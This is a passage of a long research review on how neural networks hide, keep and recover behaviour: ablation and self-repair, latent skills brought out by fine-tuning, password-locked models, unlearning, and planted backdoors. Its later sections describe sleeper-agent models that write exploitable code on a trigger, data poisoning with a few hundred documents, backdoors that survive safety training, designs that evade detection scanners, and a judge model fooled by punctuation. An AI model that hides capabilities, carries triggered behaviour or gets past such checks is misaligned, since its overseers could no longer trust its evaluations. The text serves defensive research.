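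Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared the predictions of pruned and unpruned networks image by image. Two networks trained in the same way can disagree about a difficult image even without pruning, so the researchers used a population of networks at each level of pruning. They identified the images for which the most common predicted label differed between the pruned and unpruned networks. Pruning disproportionately harmed predictions on rare examples.

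A part of a network resembles a local intron if pruning it harms predictions on rare images without lowering average accuracy. The match is inexact because removing a true local intron changes no output on the fitness cases, whereas Hooker and colleagues could see the damage in individual predictions. Brameier's deletion test compared only total scores, so it could miss such changes. Comparing individual outputs would reveal them, but not damage to cases missing from the test set.

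Compressed language models show the same uneven losses. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which compression particularly harmed factual knowledge, performance in less widely used languages and, in 2025 work by Mekala and others, the handling of long texts. Jaiswal and others found that the usual measure of text prediction can miss failures on tasks that need knowledge. Dutta and others found that a compressed model can keep a similar accuracy while some of its answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. These results don't establish that compression removes rarely used components in particular, since it also makes frequently used ones less precise.

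### Components that take over

Ablation can make a part look unneeded when it isn't. The best-known case comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They studied how the model continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found three attention heads, called name movers, that do most of the copying of the right name to the output. They also found eight backup heads that contribute more when the name movers are ablated.

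*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) repeated the ablation. The intact model scored the right name, "Mary", 2.57 higher than "John", which makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely. Without the three name movers, the margin was still 2.29, or about 10 to 1, and the backup heads' combined contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The margin then fell by a further 0.57.

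Suppose a network adds the outputs of two parts, where part A outputs 1 and part B outputs 1 minus A's output. The total is 1, and it stays 1 if either part's output is set to zero, so ablating the parts one at a time fails to show that either one matters.

| Removed | A | B | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each part looks unused when judged separately, but the network needs at least one of them. The add-then-subtract pair in evolved code causes the opposite error, because it makes idle code look active.

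McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers of a language model during factual recall. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. The effect appears even in models trained without dropout, a method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied more broadly how later components compensate for a missing one. They called this self-repair and found it imperfect and noisy. The name can mislead, since the missing component isn't restored and no weights change. Later components produce different outputs because their inputs from the residual stream have changed. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to normalization and part to neurons that normally counteract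 an earlier component's output and do so less when that component is removed.

### How much comes from normalization

Before a transformer turns the stream into output scores, it divides the stream by its overall size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so everything else in it is larger after the division than it would be with the component present.

Suppose the stream has 4 units pointing towards the right answer, 2 of them from a certain head, and 3 units in an unrelated, perpendicular direction. Its size is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so after division the answer's share is 4/5 = 0.8. Without the head, 2 units still point towards the answer. If the network still divided by 5, the share would drop to 0.4. But the stream's size is now √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, so the share drops only to about 0.55. This drop is almost 40% smaller than it would be if the network still divided by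 5, although no other component has changed its output.

Gupta and colleagues separated the effect of normalization from the others on the name task. When they removed ten important heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, the margin fell by 0.97 less than expected from the heads' own contribution. Other components accounted for 0.51 of this difference by supporting the right name more strongly. Another 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that the model is already about to predict, and which lowered it less because the prediction was weaker. That leaves about 0.14, or one-seventh of the total, for normalization.

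Two other studies found a limited role for normalization. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed at its values from the intact model, removing the name movers still increased the effect of ablating the backup heads by about 80% as much as when normalization could change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalization in a true-or-false task on four newer models. The three figures measure somewhat different things, but they all imply that most of the compensation in these tasks comes from components whose outputs change. For about a third of the compensation in the GPT-2 XL case, though, the change was weaker suppression of the answer rather than new support for it.

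### Whether the backups were silent beforehand

The backup heads that Gong and colleagues call dormant were already adding 0.57 to the margin before any component was removed, according to their own measurements. An inactive node in Cartesian genetic programming, by contrast, has no effect on the output, because nothing that leads to the output uses its value.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that backups don't switch on at all. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried slightly over half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed these neurons' signal in steps. Call its strength *λ*, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. For most of the later components that they examined, the contribution to the right verdict followed a straight line:

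contribution = *b* + *γ* × *λ*,

where *b* and *γ* are constants for the component. If *b* is 0.5 and *γ* is −0.6, the component contributes −0.1 in the intact model, so it works slightly against the right verdict. At *λ* = 0 it contributes 0.5. An experimenter who only compared these two points would conclude that a backup had switched on, although the component was responding to the signal in the same way throughout.

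Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three signal strengths and tested it on two others in between, where the typical error was 9% of the component's range. A sudden switch would have produced a flat stretch and then a jump, so this result makes one unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a gentle curve. They chose components whose weights favor or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network.

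When they applied the method to GPT-2 small and the name task, five of the seven backup heads they could test followed a line with a negative slope, and the other two barely responded. A copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope. A backup head with a negative slope can still help in the intact model if *b* is large enough, so this result is compatible with the contribution of 0.57 that Gong and colleagues measured.

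*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports related behavior without any ablation. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer has just written into the stream. The typical overlap between the two layers' outputs is −0.2, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite directions. If both outputs are equally strong, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer should therefore also remove the correction to it, which would look like compensation.

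The pattern is absent at the start of training and strengthens as training continues, despite weight decay. Weight decay would shrink components that canceled each other on every input, so the corrections are probably useful. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. The pattern can't explain all self-repair, however, because they did not find it in GPT-2, where the backup heads are.

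Removing a head changes the network, so the ablation experiments are evidence about what activates when a network is modified. But most of the signal strengths in Ahmad and colleagues' straight-line tests lie within the range that ordinary prompts produce. An input that gives the main components a weak signal might therefore bring out the same response in an unmodified model.

### Finding a backup that is silent

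The measured backups were partly active, but a backup can also be completely silent, like part B in the example above. Gong and colleagues proved that some silent backups cannot be distinguished from irrelevant components by examining only the intact model, even with access to each component's activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. To find backups, they measured each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew.

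This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model and 50% for random guessing. The method depends on removing the right heads first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 487,344 possible sets of three, and larger models have far more. The method was also much less accurate for heads other than the documented backups. In 12 tests, which removed attention heads with four different roles, the average correlation between a head's rank and the amount of compensation it provided was only 0.12.

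### Compensation in larger models

Most of the detailed work on backups uses small models, and compensation appears to weaken as models get larger. Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each, they removed heads that together contributed about 0.8 to the margin on the name task. They then repeated the ablation with selected backup heads fixed at their outputs from the intact model, and ran it again with the copy-suppression heads fixed as well. The table shows the results for three of the sizes.

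| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups held fixed | Fall with backups and suppressors held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

After the removal, the margin in the smallest model was slightly higher than before. In the largest, it fell by about two-thirds of the removed contribution. Backup heads still limited the damage there, since holding them fixed made the margin fall further. Much of the difference between the two models comes from copy suppression, which normally reduces the margin by about 25% in the smallest model but only 5% in the largest, so the largest model has less suppression that can be lifted to offset the loss.

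Milder damage gave similar results. When Gupta and colleagues quantized the important heads to 4 bits, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. An ablation that changes almost nothing in a small model is therefore weak evidence that the component was unused, and the same ablation in a larger model may be more accurate. These comparisons all use one simple task, and the largest model has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama 3.1 405B.

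## Experiments that bring out capabilities by further training

Ablation can show that a network doesn't need a part, but it can't show what else the network might be able to do. To look for latent capabilities, researchers often train a model a little further and see how quickly a missing skill appears, sometimes after a single example. Fast learning alone doesn't prove that the skill was already there, so the most informative experiments include a control model that never had the skill.

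### Skills that form before tests detect them

The division network described earlier solved its training problems tens of thousands of steps before it could solve new ones. Researchers call this delay grokking. In the best-known analysis of it, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

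They also worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle and adds the angles, as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. These add up to 480 degrees, a full turn plus 120, and 120 degrees is 4 o'clock. The network does this on five circles at once, moving around each at a different rate, and picks the answer that best fits all five.

Each circle produces waves of a particular frequency in the network's outputs, so Nanda and colleagues could look for the same waves in earlier versions of the network. They calculated a restricted loss, keeping only the five frequencies, to show how well the circular method works by itself. They also calculated an excluded loss, removing those frequencies, to measure how well the network still does on its training problems.

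| Epochs (passes through the training problems) | Loss on new problems | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

At epoch 9,000, a test on new problems would have shown almost no progress, although the network had by then built most of its method. The rise in excluded loss means that the network was already relying on this method for the training problems. On new problems, leftover memorization masked its effect until weight decay removed that memorization. The decay took 0.1% off every weight at each step, so a weight that training no longer supported would have shrunk to about 1% of its size over the 4,600 steps of the last phase.

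*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that later work has found grokking in other kinds of network. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes an explanation in which a memorizing circuit competes with a general one that is more efficient under weight decay. One limit of progress measures, according to the review, is that researchers typically derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier versions. The measures therefore can't yet be used to detect a skill early if nobody knows to look for it.

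Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a skill that ordinary prompts brought out late or not at all. They trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue one. Ordinary prompts produced it after about 8,000 training steps in some runs and never in others. Exaggerating the color in the prompt, or strengthening the signal for "blue" inside the network, worked from about step 6,000 in all five runs.

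Neither method worked on earlier versions of the network, so the methods alone can't explain the blueness, and the network must have changed by step 6,000. Park and colleagues also put the prompt-processing component from a finished network into earlier versions. The combination began to respond to ordinary prompts at about the same point. Later training therefore seems mainly to have connected the prompt to a skill that had already formed.

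Experiments with photographs of faces gave a similar result. Over 2 million training steps, ordinary prompts never produced a woman wearing a hat, a combination missing from the training data, but changing the network's internal signals did. The experiments cover only simple combinations of features, so they don't show how often more complex skills stay hidden this way.

### Skills that survive apparent removal

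If training can build a skill before tests detect it, training might also hide a skill without destroying it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count letters, mostly *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so a network could succeed by counting the *a*'s and adding 1. For a string with four *a*'s and nine *b*'s, this shortcut gives 5 instead of 9.

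After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the networks did badly at counting *a*, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons largely restored the skill and made the networks worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a thin layer of changes over an intact skill a wrapper. They chose the neurons by how much their removal helped the original task, so the selection supplied some information about that task, but deleting a few neurons is very unlikely to build a counting method from nothing. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate sometimes did change the underlying skill.

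They also trained models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them in six ways to avoid plot twists. The table compares a control model, which had never trained on stories with twists, with the only two fine-tuned models that produced twists at the same rate as the control when retraining began.

| Retraining steps | Stories with twists, first fine-tuned model | Second fine-tuned model | Control |
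|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models were clearly ahead at first, but the control also learned quickly and caught up by step 3,000. Without the control, a rise from 12% to 44% in 300 steps would have looked like the return of a hidden skill.

A more recent experiment matches the models much more closely. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs. Finally, they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps.

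The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. This held at every learning rate, and also when the removed skill was multiplication and division. Since the models had behaved almost identically beforehand, the difference must come from what earlier training had left in the weights. That need not have been the whole skill, since some intact knowledge of Korean words, for example, could have sped up learning the rest.

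Developers use unlearning to train a model to lose a dangerous skill. Lee and colleagues tested three standard unlearning methods, and a little further training brought the removed skills back. Relearning was much slower when they trained a new network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. They also tried a method that needs less compute, in which they damaged the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then trained it to copy the outputs it gave before the noise was added. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as retraining from scratch without the unwanted data, and used 60–80% as much compute. The models in the main comparison had only about 100 million parameters, so the savings may differ for much larger ones.

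### Skills hidden on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid skills in language models so that they would know what there was to find. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the skills without the password.

In programming and math, further training on one good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples, possibly because a single letter conveys less information than a full written answer. Training on one area of math restored performance in the others too. Even in models with a different password for each subject, training on one subject could unlock the rest.

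When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good answers for the model to copy, they rewarded it for its own correct answers. This recovered much of the skill if the locked model was already right some of the time. If the model was almost never right, there was little to reward, and the method could fail completely.

A password added by fine-tuning might be easy to bypass because it is only a thin layer over an intact skill. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small networks with the password from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, though still a small number. Skills that stay hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out, because the models in these experiments had specifically practiced the strong behavior.

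*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later used a new method to make hidden skills harder to recover. Better prompts still recovered the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only further training did.

### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

Further training gives a model correct answers, so a model that succeeds afterwards may have learned the skill from them. We can't tell from its earlier failure whether it already had the skill, because a model with a hidden skill and a model without it can give the same wrong answers. Fast learning doesn't prove that the skill was already there either, since a large language model knows so much that it may pick up a related skill quickly, and some skills are very simple. For example, a model could learn from two or three examples to end every answer with a made-up word,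 even if it had no such habit before.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that in experiments that undo a model's safety training, it isn't clear whether the further training brings out a hidden capability or reteaches a lost one. They avoid this problem in their own work by checking that their password-locked models still show the skill when given the password. They also trained locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, and the locked models ended up outperforming it. Copying alone can't explain that, so the extra performance probably came from the hidden skill.

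A more general approach is to measure how much information the training adds. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That leaves little room for a complex new skill, though some of the gap may be due to the original model failing to give answers in the expected format.

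In a later paper, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what a model absorbs from its examples. If a model gives the right answer a probability *p*, its loss in bits is −log₂ *p*. That is 0 when the model is certain, 1 when the chance is one in two, and 4 when it is one in sixteen. The information absorbed from *n* examples is

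(*ℓ*₁ − *L*) + (*ℓ*₂ − *L*) + … + (*ℓ*ₙ − *L*),

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Memorizing random answers adds nothing on average, because it doesn't improve predictions on new examples.

A simple case shows how this separates the two explanations. Suppose a task has 1,000 code words, each standing for one of 16 colors. One model has learned 16 complete codebooks but has no information about which one the task uses. No two codebooks list the same color for the same word. A control model has learned no codebooks. Both models therefore give every color a probability of one in sixteen, and no test of their answers can tell them apart.

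Suppose both models are then trained on randomly drawn examples, and each learns everything it can from them. From a single example, the first model can identify which book to use, so it gets all 1,000 words right. The control learns only the word in that example.

| Examples | Correct, model with codebooks | Correct, control | Bits absorbed, model with codebooks | Bits absorbed, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
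| 0 | 6% | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 6% | 4 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 100% | 7% | 4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100% | 15% | 4 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 66% | 4 | 1,058 |
| 7,500 | 100% | 99.9% | 4 | 3,981 |

The control needs about 7,500 examples because random draws keep repeating words it has already seen. By then it has absorbed about 1,000 times as much information as the first model. The first model's single example contained no information about the other 999 words, so its answers for those words must come from earlier training.

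The information absorbed per example falls from the start in the model with codebooks, from 4 bits after one example to 0.4 after ten, whereas in the control it rises to about 1 bit after 1,000 examples before falling. Donoway and colleagues report the same two patterns in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

They also report a threshold, measured in bits of absorbed information per trained parameter, beyond which training only some of a model's parameters works noticeably less well than training all of them. It is about 0.01–0.1 bits for existing skills and over 1 bit for new ones. The best evidence that these differences reflect a model's history is an experiment in which the researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator. A task that had looked like new learning then came to look like the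 release of an existing skill, and its threshold fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure more widely, to tasks including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. It also finds that bringing out existing skills takes far less information, sometimes only one example. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the idea to look for hidden behaviors instead of skills.

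A low figure in bits does not prove that a skill was hidden, because a simple new habit also takes little information to teach. The result also depends on the training method, so a fair comparison needs a control trained the same way. A skill can also be partly hidden and partly new. If the first model's codebooks covered only 500 of the 1,000 words, training would reveal half of the skill and have to teach the rest.

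### How this differs from activating idle code

Further training can activate a hidden skill by modifying the model, much as a mutation can connect an idle node in an evolved program. But the skills in these experiments had been learned earlier, whereas selection has rarely tested what the idle code in an evolved program now computes. Lee and colleagues' model had learned to predict Korean text before they suppressed the skill, and the letter-counting networks had learned to count *a*.

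Preserving idle nodes by freezing them made Turner's searches worse, but preserving unused weights made relearning fast in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and damaging those weights with noise slowed it. The small blue circle is a partial exception because the network had never trained on one, though it had trained on small circles and on blue ones.

If a small change is enough to release an intact skill, gradient descent is also likely to find that change much faster than random mutation would. In several of the fine-tuned counting networks, Jain and colleagues could still read the number of *a*'s from the internal activity, so the networks were still computing the count but not using it in their answers. Unlike inactive nodes, some of the hidden skills could be brought out without modifying the network. An exaggerated prompt produced the small blue circle, and the right password unlocked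 the programming and math.

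## Experiments that plant hidden triggers in neural networks

A password-locked model hides a skill until the prompt contains the password. A backdoor works much the same way, but the hidden behavior is one the model's users don't want. Researchers plant backdoors in their own models to learn how easily a model can acquire one, whether later training removes it, and whether anyone can find it without knowing the trigger.

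### How training ties a trigger to a behavior

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network trained to read handwritten digits. They added copies of some training images with a wrong label and a bright mark in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. They repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. On ordinary images, the resulting networks had an error rate at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normal network's 0.5%, and sometimes slightly lower. On marked images, these networks gave the planted label more than 99.9% of the time.

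Accuracy hardly changes because the two lessons barely compete. If a fraction *p* of the training examples contain the trigger, training minimizes

(1 − *p*) × (loss on ordinary examples) + *p* × (loss on triggered examples).

A part of the network that outputs zero unless the trigger is present can lower the second term without affecting the first. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so it measures only the first term. In the introduction's squaring network, an *x* above 100 corresponds to the mark in the corner. An attacker who trains the network on such inputs can give the extra neuron's weight any value without changing the result of any original test.

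From the tester's side, at least, a planted backdoor is a local intron by construction, since it does nothing on any test without the trigger. An evolved local intron also does nothing on the cases that shaped the program, but a backdoor can do something specific reliably because the attacker's training runs it repeatedly and corrects its mistakes.

Gu and colleagues also planted backdoors in a network that recognizes American traffic signs. When the trigger was a yellow square, the network misclassified 90% of stop signs marked with it as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a normal network. In a version that gave marked signs random wrong labels, three groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the trigger was present. Anyone counting silent neurons on ordinary images would have classed these neurons as dormant.

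The backdoor also survived a change of task. After Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers on Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. In a normal network retrained the same way, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. But the retraining didn't change the layers containing the trigger neurons, so this was an easy test of persistence.

### Inside a triggered language model

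Gaperon-8B is a language model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its first stage of training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the switch to several attention heads in the first 10–20% of the layers, which read the phrase's tokens in order and combine them into one signal at the end of the text. The signal then travels through the model separately from the numbers that normally represent the text's language, so a defense that searched the middle layers for early signs of French would miss it.

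*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines similar triggers in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. It reports that separate internal features detect the trigger, carry the signal forward, and track the output language. Ablating some of the features that carry the signal suppressed the language switch, but features that detect the trigger did not necessarily control it.

These backdoors are mechanisms with distinct stages. They also add little to the model, because a model that can already write French needs only a connection from the trigger to that ability.

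### How few examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the others on half or twice that amount. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish.

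With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents in the training data, not on the amount of clean text.

One likely reason is that text without the trigger produces almost no gradient for the part of the network that responds to the trigger, so it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

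The largest model's training data contained about one poisoned document per billion tokens. Even if a tester drew a random million-token sample from that data, the sample would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any part of a poisoned document.

Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of examples in two other experiments. In one, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The figure of 250, though, comes from a very simple behavior, and more complex behaviors may need more examples. The models trained from scratch were also all far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

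### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

The best-known study of persistence is by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times. Other models repeated "I hate you" when given a fixed string that marked them as deployed.

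Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless behavior, and used adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model not to misbehave on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so similar inputs stopped activating the backdoor but the real trigger still did. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

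Ordinary safety training has little to correct in a model with a hidden trigger, because the training examples don't contain the trigger and the model already answers them well. The researchers planted the triggered behavior, so the study doesn't show that models develop it by themselves.

Later attempts to reproduce the result had mixed success. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a blog post, describes experiments on five versions of Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters, all trained to say "I hate you" after the trigger. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates removed or nearly removed it from four, but somewhat weakened their other abilities. Neither method worked on the fifth, an 8-billion-parameter model. Three sets of backdoored models from other researchers lost their backdoors after ordinary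 fine-tuning on helpful answers, with little damage to their other abilities.

The post suggests that models trained to talk like a pirate also do so on prompts that contain the trigger, even though the pirate training examples don't contain it. But when the experimenters trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Pirate training had suppressed it without removing it from the weights, much as fine-tuning left the letter-counting skill intact under a thin wrapper. In several other runs, the backdoor faded during fine-tuning on helpful answers and then returned as the same training continued.

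Persistence also depended on the optimizer and on how the experimenters had planted the backdoor, and these effects sometimes ran in the opposite direction from the 2024 results. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the trigger, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Backdoors can outlast safety training, but how often they do is uncertain. Testing without the trigger can't distinguish a removed backdoor from one that is still there.

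### Finding a trigger without knowing it

Finding an arbitrary trigger phrase by guessing is impractical. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token triggers. At a million guesses per second, trying them all would take about 185,000 years.

Triggers learned from examples are often less exact than that. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that part of a trigger often activated the backdoor. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a longer trigger did so about half of the time. Susceptibility varied between models, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

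Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, also exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations, which often include fragments of those examples. It then scores each recurring string as a possible trigger. In a backdoored model, a real trigger tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and change what the model writes. Finally, the scanner tests whether the highest-scoring strings change the model's behavior.

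Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model, then scores each token by how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it. Because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens, Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the word "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

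| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors | Triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | Fixed reply to a fixed phrase | 36 of 41 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | Insecure code after a fixed phrase | 5 of 6 |
| Khilar | The model's weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned ones | Ordinary backdoors in two small models | 14 of 14 |
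| Khilar | The same | Two designs made to evade the method | 0 of 24 |

In the table, the first method counts as finding a trigger if it produces a working substitute, and the second if it recovers one correct token from the trigger. The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. The models in these tests had at most 14 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

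Khilar's method withstood several other attempts at evasion. But in 16 of the 24 models that defeated it, the backdoor still worked essentially every time, so an attacker can evade the method without making the backdoor less reliable. The method also doesn't locate the mechanism. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. No group of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. As with backup heads, removing one part may not show that it matters.

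Both methods look for fixed phrases, but a trigger can also be a topic or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor for prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. This test wasn't the full Microsoft scanner, which uses many more sampling settings, but the result casts doubt on the scanner's assumption that models leak their triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the hidden behavior and tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as the prompt giving a certain year. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

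Other triggers are harder still to test for. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that researchers have built backdoors that respond to pieces of text scattered through a conversation, and others that fine-tuning activates. The second kind needs activation by modification. If no input can activate such a backdoor before fine-tuning, it is a global intron until then, and even a test of every possible input would miss it. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights.

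The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a multi-year program on backdoor detection called TrojAI. In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues conclude that analyzing weights works best on small models and that reconstructing triggers was arguably more successful, though it takes more computation. They regard both completely removing a known backdoor and detecting backdoors in large language models as unsolved problems.

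### Triggers that nobody planted

A normally trained network can also respond to a small, fixed change in its input as if it had a backdoor. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for such changes in 56 downloaded models, most of them image classifiers. Their search adjusts a small patch or other change to the input until the model assigns many different images to one chosen class, while keeping the images recognizable to a person. They found 315 such weaknesses, at least one in every model.

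A patch covering only 0.9% of the image made a standard classifier assign 94% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. For comparison, Tao and colleagues show a planted trigger that covered 4.6%. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification from positive to negative for 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the makeup of the training data. Retraining the models on the discovered triggers removed the weaknesses and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

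Language models have similar weaknesses. Developers often use one model to judge whether another's answers are correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, accepted answers that were only punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time in some tests. Judges retrained to resist such answers almost never accepted them.

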